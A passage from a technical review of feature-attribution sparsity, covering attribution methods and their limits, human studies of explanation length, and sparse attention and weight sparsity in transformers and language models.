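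They prove a version of this for a simplified task. In the smallest example, each input has ten features. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. An ordinary network with one very wide hidden layer had equal gradients on the first five features and none on the last five. An adversarially trained network had a clear gradient only on the feature that gave the class.

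The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it omits the adversarially trained network's dependence on the second feature. The network must depend on that feature, because it correctly classified every example, including those where the second feature carries the class. When the first feature carries the class, the gradient on the second is nearly zero only because the output barely changes as the second feature varies around zero. The ordinary network's five gradients accurately show which features could change its output, though the single gradient better shows which feature determined the output for a given example.

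### Attributions with a baseline

Integrated gradients accounts for the steep unit in the loan example. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution is 4, because the average gradient from baseline to input must equal the change in the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. In their two-feature example, both methods give each feature an attribution of 0.5.

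However, the average has to include the steep part. If we estimate the integral for the steep unit from the midpoints of four equal intervals, the attribution is 0.2, and with five intervals it is 10. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also examines saturation along the path. If a penalty always used the same few points, a network could still depend on a feature without being penalized, by changing steeply only between those points. Choosing the points at random, as expected gradients does, prevents this on average.

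A feature that matters still has an attribution of zero in some other cases. The table compares three ways to detect that a feature matters, all with a baseline of zero. "Effect of removal" is the size of the change in output when only that feature moves to the baseline.

| Function and input | Feature | Gradient | Effect of removal | Integrated gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steep unit, $x=1$ | $x$ | $3\times10^{-9}$ | 4 | 4 |
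| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\min(x_1,\,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(2x-1)^2$ at $x=1$ | $x$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each method misses at least two of the four. In the third row, $x_2$ gets no attribution, although removing it would reduce the output to zero. The last row resembles the risk from body temperature. If the baseline patient is as far below normal temperature as this patient is above it, their risks are equal and temperature gets no attribution, although returning this patient's temperature to normal would lower the risk.

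The choice of baseline can also hide features, depending on how the data are stored. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make the same predictions on MNIST, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. It finds that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives different attributions for the two. Zero is black for the first network and white for the second, so the brightest parts of the pen strokes get no attribution in the second. Using a black image as the baseline for both networks removes the difference.

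### What the impossibility theorem covers

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that these examples aren't isolated. They describe an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Their theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

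Suppose someone sees only the attribution of a feature and has to decide whether the output changes when the feature moves within a small range around its current value. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting a change, over all models where there is one, and the specificity the lowest probability of correctly reporting no change, over all models where there is none. The theorem states that

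$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which random guessing achieves too.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input $x$ fixed and changes it elsewhere. With a single feature, completeness means that the attribution equals $f(x)-\mathbb E f(X)$, where $X$ comes from the baseline distribution. Raising or lowering the function far from $x$ changes the average, so we can give the attribution any value. A model that is flat near $x$ and one that is steep there can therefore have the same attribution. The theorem requires a baseline distribution that extends outside the small range around $x$ and a set of models rich enough to contain such functions. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough.

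The theorem concerns the worst case over many models, and attributions may be more reliable for a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the size of its attribution predicted a large change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

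Some of this failure arises because the experiment tests small changes, while SHAP and integrated gradients describe the difference from a baseline that may be far away. Gradients are better suited to small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small ones. As printed, their result allows the same size of change to be used for a whole class of models, but this requires a limit on how sharply the models can curve. Without that limit, the class could include both a constant function and a very narrow parabola, which have the same zero gradient at the parabola's lowest point even though only the constant function stays flat around it.

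The result is a smaller problem for global sparsity than for per-input sparsity. In a model that sums functions of single features, a feature may get zero attribution for one applicant only because her value gives an average result. If the feature gets zero attribution for every applicant, its function is constant over the data, so the model doesn't use it there.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

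### Changing the features directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from attributions. For one feature, this takes little computation. Suppose the output has a slope of at most 1 and we want to detect any change of at least 0.01 as the feature moves over a range of 0.05. Such a change must affect at least a fifth of the range, so eleven random values detect it more than 90% of the time. If the slope can be as high as 50, like that of the steep unit, detecting it as reliably takes about 575 values. For ten features that may change together, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are necessary even with a slope of at most 1, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

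A claim that three features explain a prediction needs a less exhaustive test. One can keep those three and repeatedly replace all the others together with values from real examples. This test exposed the missing indicators in the synthetic data. It can also reveal when an explanation omits two features that can substitute for each other. A few hundred replacements measure how often the prediction stays the same, but they can't rule out rare combinations that would change it.

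Like the searches for sufficient reasons, this test can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so the prediction may change only because the input is strange. Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring changes in probabilities or accuracy rather than logits, since an added function $g$ can change the logits without affecting any decision.

A network with hard masks trains its predictor on incomplete inputs, so they are not a new kind of input for it. The masks also guarantee that the predictor does not read the values of masked features, which a small attribution does not guarantee. This applies only to the predictor, because the selector still reads every feature.

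### Retraining without the features

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR, which removes the features with the largest attributions from every training and test example, trains a new network on what remains, and measures the drop in accuracy. Because the new network has trained on incomplete inputs, the drop can no longer be explained by unfamiliar inputs. The test takes a lot of compute because it repeats the training five times for every attribution method and every share of features removed.

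In one such test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing up to 70% of the pixels, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked highest, didn't lower the new network's accuracy. Several other methods did find pixels whose removal lowered accuracy. This suggests that integrated gradients is poor at identifying indispensable pixels.

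But retraining measures whether the remaining features contain enough information for the task, not whether the original network used the removed ones. If two laboratory tests measure the same thing, a new network can learn to use the second when the first is removed. The benchmark paper notes that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels.

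The test also seems to give smooth maps higher scores. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, blurring one method's attributions raised its score to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and a related test. The bias probably lowers the scores of sparse attributions on images, because removing a few scattered pixels leaves neighbours with almost the same colour.

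### Tests that disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that common tests of whether an explanation reflects the model give conflicting results. The function $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ shows how this can happen. An explanation that names only $x_1$ has perfect sufficiency, because keeping $x_1$ alone preserves the output, but the worst possible comprehensiveness, because removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output.

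A third test, infidelity, averages the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. If we remove one feature at a time, the gradient's attributions of $(0,0)$ have a perfect infidelity of 0, while integrated gradients' attributions of $(0.5,\,0.5)$ have an infidelity of 0.25. If we remove both features together, the gradient's infidelity is 1 and that of integrated gradients is 0. Which method scores better depends only on which removals the test includes.

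*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that complete methods automatically pass a test of whether the attributions add up to the change in output, so passing does not show whether a feature with a small attribution matters.

The most direct recent comparison of attributions with measured effects concerns a language model's internal features instead of its inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 of these features and compared the effects with the features' attributions. The size of a feature's attribution correlated weakly with its measured importance, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small network, both statistically significant. The attributions did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. A small attribution is therefore some evidence that a feature matters little, but many features can still have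 larger effects than their attributions suggest.

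## Do people understand a model better when explanations name fewer features?

People predict a model's output more accurately when it uses few features and they can see how it uses them. There is much less evidence that fewer features help people decide when to trust a model. How much people like an explanation, or how easy they find it, doesn't always match how well they predict the output or decide when to trust the model. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and recruited laypeople online.

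### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predicted prices. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Both versions of the model predicted the same rounded prices for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

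For each apartment, participants guessed the price the model would predict, then saw the model's prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows average results from the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants. The last column is for an unusual apartment, discussed below.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Error of own estimate | Own estimate for unusual apartment |
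| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

When participants could see the model's weights, cutting it from eight features to two halved their error in guessing the price it predicted. Working backwards from the test statistic, we estimate that participants' average errors were about 0.9 standard deviations lower with the visible two-feature model than with the other three. This large effect appeared again when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. Showing all eight weights led to worse guesses than showing none, so visible weights helped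 only when there were few of them.

People can easily predict the output of the visible two-feature model by multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the square feet by $1,000, then adding a constant. A list of attributions for one prediction doesn't provide such a formula. If a bank's model gives an applicant's income an attribution of 0.3, we can't infer from this what the model will predict for the next applicant, especially if her decision depends on other features. The result may therefore not carry over to per-input sparsity.

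Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested people on sets of if-then rules recommending food or medicine for imaginary aliens. Participants had to predict the rules' recommendation, check a proposed one, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference. One experiment varied the number of lines in the rule set (two, five or ten) and the number of terms in each line's conclusion (two or five). Another varied the number of intermediate concepts (one, three or five), such as "windy" standing for a combination of other facts.

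Each additional line added about 1.2 seconds to response time in the medical version and 1.0 seconds in the food version, so people took eight or nine seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2. Each intermediate concept added about six seconds. But none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over difficult rules instead of making more mistakes.

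The paper's p-values imply that, after correction for the 66 tests it lists, the number of lines had a significant effect on response time only in the medical version. The paper reports a significant effect only in the food version, but the two effects are almost the same size, so the mistake matters little. A bigger limitation is that only 367 of the 900 recruits passed the practice questions and other checks, so the results describe people who are fairly good at following rules.

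In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) came closer to per-input sparsity. They wrote several functions by hand, including one that a short explanation can describe accurately only by naming different features for different inputs. In their example, the short explanation names two of four features, while the full one names three or four. Participants used one kind of explanation to predict whether the function would classify an alien as healthy or sick.

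Without time pressure, people did about equally well with short and full explanations. The paper reports that short ones were better under time pressure (p < 0.01), but its table shows no significant difference when all participants are included. The advantage seems to appear only in the better-scoring half of each group. Choosing participants by their scores and then comparing those scores makes differences look more certain than they are. Each full group also had only about ten people.

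In another task, participants judged whether a change in one measurement would raise or lower an alien's risk. They did better with explanations that stayed the same for similar inputs than with short explanations that varied (p < 0.01). The function being explained had an overall trend with small waves on top, and the stable explanations described the trend. This suggests that per-input sparsity could make it harder for people to learn how a model behaves in general if the named features change from case to case.

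### Deciding when to follow the model

On ordinary apartments, people would have made smaller errors by copying the model's price than by adjusting it, so better-placed trust would have meant staying closer to that price. Participants with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer than those with the hidden eight-feature model. Their estimates differed from the model's by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for the hidden model. The test statistic makes a true difference of more than about $20,000 between the two groups unlikely.

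A third experiment, with about 1,000 participants, measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's prediction. The weight of advice is the fraction of that gap they closed. If someone first estimates $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and the person settles on $1.2 million, it is 0.5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues again found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

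Good judgement also means departing from the model when it is wrong. The researchers invented an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. It has no true price, but the model overpriced it because it values every bathroom at $350,000. Participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who didn't.

In the last column of the table, the estimates are about $100,000 higher with two features than with eight, whether or not the weights were visible. This suggests that fewer features also made people follow this mistake more closely. The paper reports no test of this difference, and the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features. But a harmful effect of fewer features is possible, because subtracting the effect of visible weights from their overall test gives a p-value for the number of features that could be as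 low as 0.04, and 0.01 in the replication.

The fourth experiment used only two-feature models. As before, showing people the weights made them worse at correcting inflated prices, but this disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distract people from the apartment itself, which would mean that even a two-feature explanation can be distracting. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how to measure reliance on AI, finds mixed results overall but positive effects for methods that make people deliberate.

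In another test of trust, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to choose which of two models that predict Airbnb prices would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the New York model was the correct choice for New York listings. Participants saw explanations of the two models that showed between 1 and 19 of the most important features.

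Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features mattered. The estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct choice was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each additional feature, going from 1 to 19 features could move a 50% success rate to anywhere from 37% to 75%, so a large effect is still possible. People also learned little from explanations of any length. They chose correctly 54.8% of the time with random explanations, 61.6% with SHAP and 50.9% with the weights of a ridge regression.

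Short explanations were clearly worse for detecting the use of a forbidden trait. Nofshin and colleagues asked participants whether an imaginary doctor had used such a trait in a diagnosis. The trait often had a small but real influence, which the full explanations showed and the short ones could omit. Participants did better with the full explanations (p < 0.01), even though the groups were small. This result applies to explanations that leave out features the function uses. Training a model to stop using the trait would avoid the problem, as long as the trait's small attribution reflected a real lack of influence.

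### Liking the explanation

People tend to find shorter explanations easier. In the experiments of Lage and colleagues, participants rated difficulty from 1 to 5 after each question. Each additional line raised the rating by 0.05, so going from 2 to 10 lines raised it by 0.4 points, and each intermediate concept raised it by about 0.2. An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), used similar rules about aliens. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), it tested 100 people and also found that larger explanations lowered satisfaction.

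In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.23). In the replication, it was smaller and not statistically significant.

More detail can also make people trust a model too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this but reduced trust, so a designer who selected explanations by how much users trusted them would have favored those that caused over-reliance.

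### Seven, plus or minus two

Researchers often justify a limit on features by citing George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold seven items in working memory, plus or minus two. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) criticises this habit, noting that claims about how many features an explanation should change rest on intuition, "sometimes with a hand-wave to psychological research on working memory limitations". Where papers give a number, it ranges from one or two features to between 8 and 30. The question of how many features to allow also applies to SEV, which counts the changes needed to reverse a decision.

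In a memory-span test, people repeat a list they can no longer see, but an explanation usually stays on the screen. Readers have to use it, for example by weighing the features against each other, and how hard that is depends on the task. Checking whether a list contains a forbidden feature is easy even with twenty entries, while adding up eight weighted numbers in one's head is hard.

The experiments don't show a boundary at seven either. Eight features are within Miller's range of five to nine, yet people's error in predicting the model's output was twice as high for the visible eight-feature model as for the two-feature one. Ten lines of rules are outside the range but didn't significantly reduce accuracy.

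Miller's items also depend on how a person groups information, so one item can cover several features. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise them, but three to someone who reads CIA, FBI and NSA. An experienced loan officer might similarly treat income, debts and monthly payments as one idea, affordability. The right limit on features would then depend on the reader. But grouping features doesn't always help. When Lage and colleagues gave intermediate concepts their own names and definitions, people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the same combinations were written out inside the rules. Memory research therefore gives a reason to expect that long explanations are harder, but it doesn't support a particular number of features.

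### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these studies changed the display or used a model that is simple for every input.

| Task | What varied | Relation to sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apartment prices | Two or eight features in a linear model | Global sparsity, with features chosen in advance |
| Rules about aliens | Length and structure of hand-written rules | Complexity of the whole model |
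| Airbnb prices | Number of features displayed | Shortened display of the same model |
| Alien diagnoses | Short or full explanations | Hand-written functions, one with per-input sparsity |
| Film reviews | Share of the text revealed | Per-input selection learned in training |

The film-review study, *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), comes closest to a user test of a model trained to rely on few features for each input. The model learned which parts of a review to reveal, and people tried to predict its label from those parts. When the model revealed 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen text of the same length. Their accuracy rose with longer selections and began to level off at around 40% of the text.

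This conflicts with the L2X result on film reviews, where people shown only ten words, about 4% of an average review, agreed with the classifier 84% of the time, so length alone can't explain the difference. Training L2X to imitate an existing classifier may have favoured words with an obvious sentiment.

No user study appears to have compared an ordinary network with one trained to have sparse attributions through a gradient penalty, an attribution prior or adversarial training. Such a study would need to show participants explanations of the same length for both networks, as well as the full explanations. Otherwise, any benefit could come from the shorter list alone, and truncating the ordinary network's explanations would shorten them without changing the model.

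Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to have filled this gap. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures understanding and trust separately, but it compares explanations that give a single value with ones that give an interval. Only the intervals significantly improved both compared with no explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that people depend more on AI as tasks become more complex, counting four variables as low complexity and twelve as high. Those studies make the decision harder, so they don't isolate the effect of a longer explanation.

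A more direct approach is to involve people in training. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues describe sparsity as an easily measured proxy for interpretability and optimise for human performance instead. Their method favours models whose labels users can predict quickly, according to a reviewer's summary published by the NIPS conference (2018). Scoring each model requires a user study, so they score only models that already fit the data well.

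## Can these constraints be applied to transformers and language models?

A gradient penalty needs only a small change to work with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But nobody appears to have trained a current large language model to have sparse input attributions. Recent work instead reduces the number of connections inside language models. This makes their computations easier to trace, but a prediction that uses few connections can still depend on many words.

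### A penalty on each token

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, an embedding has 768 numbers, so the input gradient for a 50-token sentence has 38,400 entries. A pixel's brightness means something by itself, but a single number in an embedding doesn't necessarily carry any specific information, as *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out. A penalty that counts tokens therefore has to combine each token's gradient entries first.

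Let $X_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ the output whose gradient we penalise. The counterpart of the Neural LASSO's penalty is

$$\Omega=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial X_i}\Big\|_2 .$$

The Euclidean norm measures the size of each token's gradient, and the sum of these norms over tokens acts as an L1 norm. Here is an example with two tokens and two numbers per embedding.

| Gradient for token 1 | Gradient for token 2 | Sum of norms | L1 norm of all entries | Sum of squares |
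| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 7 | 7 | 25 |

Only the sum of norms is lower when the output responds to one token instead of two. The ordinary L1 norm also depends on the axes of the embedding space, which are arbitrary. Rotating the axes so that the vector $(3,4)$ becomes $(5,0)$ lowers its L1 norm from 7 to 5, even though the network computes the same function.

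Because embeddings are separate points, this penalty can miss a dependence in the same way as a penalty on a yes-or-no column.

The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. For a text classifier with many layers, the second differentiation makes each training step take about two and a half times as much compute. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 predictions, each with its own attribution. Penalising every prediction would take 1,000 backward passes. Adding up the outputs first would need only one pass, but a token's effects on different predictions could then cancel. Penalising one randomly chosen prediction per text would also need only one pass, but this seems to be untested.

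### Sparse attention can still draw on many tokens

Transformers move information between tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for every token it can read and takes the weighted average of their vectors. Even if most weights are zero, the head's output can depend on many tokens, because after the first layer the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens. In "the film was not good", the vector for "good" may already include the effect of "not".

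*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) used three text classification datasets to compare ordinary attention, whose weights are never exactly zero, with sparse attention, which sets many weights to zero. The paper measured how evenly the input tokens influenced each internal vector, using entropy scaled from 0 (one token has all the influence) to 1 (all tokens have equal influence). In transformers trained on film reviews, the average was 0.76 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention. For a 200-token review, 0.72 corresponds to about 45 equally influential tokens. Sparse attention can therefore select a few internal vectors that each depend on dozens of tokens.

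Meister and colleagues also claim that sparser attention spreads importance over more input tokens, but their results seem to show the opposite. The correlations they report between the sparsity setting and the entropy of the tokens' importance range from −0.41 to −0.94. They define a higher setting as sparser attention, so a negative correlation means that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser. Either the signs in the table or the conclusion is probably wrong. The entropy was high at every setting, however, so sparse attention still did not mean that only a few tokens were influential.

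### What researchers have tried on text classifiers

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the total size of its token attributions in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. Their accuracy figures are for that model combined with another network, so they don't show how the penalty itself affected accuracy. Sufficient subset training and selectors that extract rationales have also been used with BERT. Both limit the words behind a prediction, but neither penalises attributions.

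The nearest recent method penalises only some tokens. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, start from the penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*, which acts on features that someone has marked as irrelevant. They replace the gradient at the training example with the largest gradient nearby:

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2 .$$

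Here $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and $\xi$ is a small change to the input. A network can no longer keep the penalty low by having small gradients at the example but large ones right next to it. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it, for example by trying random changes.

They applied the method to networks as large as BERT and report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods across their experiments. This result concerns avoiding misleading features and doesn't measure sparsity. Marking every token as irrelevant wouldn't turn the method into a sparsity penalty, because the formula takes one Euclidean norm over the whole text, which favours spreading the gradient across tokens that carry the same information.

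Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that learns to estimate each token's influence on a language model from the model's attention weights. This takes much less computation than removing tokens and measuring the effect. Deleting the less important parts of a document before the model answered questions about it improved the answers. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparseness term in training, but only for a separate network that explains a classifier of Alzheimer's disease.

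### Sparse derivatives between internal features

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* applies an L1 penalty inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from tens of thousands. These directions are often called features, but this report calls them "internal features" to distinguish them from the model's inputs.

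The method trains two autoencoders together, one on the input $x$ of a feedforward layer and one on its output $y$. A feedforward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

The first two terms measure how badly the autoencoders reproduce the two vectors. $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, and $k$ is the number of internal features each autoencoder keeps for a token.

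With 32,000 internal features on each side, $J$ has about a billion entries per token. But an entry can be nonzero only if both of its features are active, so with $k=32$ at most 1,024 entries are nonzero. A formula derived by hand computes them without the usual repeated backward passes. In a timing test, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary autoencoder. Two ordinary ones would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty added less than 10% to the training time.

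On language models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. With a well-chosen penalty strength, replacing the model's vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using ordinary autoencoders did. Automatic interpretability ratings of the internal features stayed about the same. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions worse, mostly on the output side.

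The paper also tests whether a small derivative hides a larger effect. In 97.7% of pairs, subtracting 1 from an input feature (the median value is 2.5) changed the output feature by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. Saturation is therefore much less of a problem here than it can be for input gradients.

However, the method doesn't limit how many input tokens a prediction depends on. It leaves the language model's own weights unchanged, so the model depends on the same tokens as before. And because a feedforward layer processes each position separately, $J$ contains no information about how many tokens contributed to the vector at that position. The method covers one layer at a time, and it would need adapting for most recent language models, which use a different type of feedforward layer.

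### Removing attention connections

Attention determines which tokens can exchange information, so limiting it comes closer to limiting the input. In *Breaking BERT*, Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022) removed attention connections from BERT using masks based on properties such as syntax and the distance between tokens. They found that removing at least 78% of the connections in later layers could have little effect, but that removing connections throughout the network clearly reduced performance.

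Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, remove far more connections by continuing to train an existing language model. Position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, which describes what it is looking for, and position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which describes what it offers. A random gate $A_{ij}$ opens the connection with probability $\sigma(q_i^Tk_j)$, so different texts can use different connections. Training solves

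$$\min_\theta\sum_l\mathbb E\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le\tau,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$ and $L$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The user sets the acceptable loss $\tau$, and a multiplier adjusts the pressure towards fewer connections during training.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
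| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before training → target | 3.48 → 3.50 | 2.25 → 2.29 |
| Connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. The models therefore gave the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability on average, a small reduction given that more than 99.5% of the connections were removed. In a preliminary test, a sparse model with 1 billion parameters was about as accurate as a dense one at retrieving facts hidden in texts of up to 8,192 tokens.

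But even with this much sparsity, a prediction can still depend on many tokens. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible connections, since a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Keeping 0.22% of them leaves four or five per head, or roughly 660 across GPT-2's 144 heads. Spread over 12 layers, that is almost one connection per token in each layer. If each position attends to one other position per layer, the number of tokens it can depend on can double with each layer, so six layers are enough to reach all 64. Draye and colleagues measured how many connections and heads are needed for a prediction, not how many tokens it depends on.

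A token can also influence a position after its gate has closed, by changing the other tokens' weights. This happens because the formula, as printed, calculates attention weights over all tokens before it removes the closed connections. Suppose a GPT-2 head gives three tokens scores $q_i^Tk_j$ of 8, −8 and −8, and keeps only the first. The head divides scores by 8 before computing weights, so the first token gets a weight of 0.79. If the second score fell to −40, its gate would still be closed, but the first token's weight would rise to 0.88.

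The connections are much easier to trace than the tokens. To explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer in a letter-copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 9 attention heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. They also built attribution graphs, which show how active internal features affect one another and the predicted token. Building a graph for the sparse model took minutes instead of hours. To account for 90% of the effect of one internal feature on another, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect of "large" on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model.

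These graphs describe the new model better than the original one. On two tasks, only 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. The graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, so they leave out any effect that removed tokens have through those weights. They exist only for GPT-2, because training the autoencoder-like networks they require was too expensive for OLMo-7B.

### Removing weights

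In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the weights themselves sparse. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The same weights are zero for every input, so the connections are sparse globally, whereas the attention gates vary between inputs.

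Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it. These parts had about 16 times fewer connections than the corresponding parts of dense models with the same overall loss. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect the method to work for the largest models. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

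Two of the tasks show why the number of weights doesn't determine how many tokens a model relies on. One model used nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and these mainly copied information from the opening mark. Another model used four connections, in a simplified account, to decide whether a list was nested, but these averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Every token affects that average, if only by making the text longer.

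Suppose a model takes an average above 0.15 to mean a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly detects the nesting, but two among 40 give 0.05, so it misses the nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the connections and confirmed it in the full model. Similarly capable dense models made the same error.

### How stable are sparse accounts of a model?

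*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that some attribution graphs poorly predict the effect of switching off an internal feature. The problem comes from autoencoders that keep only the $k$ internal features with the highest scores. Suppose $k=2$ and the scores are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20. If a change elsewhere lowers the second score by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's value then drops from 0.21 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.20, but the graph predicts only a drop of 0.02 in the second.

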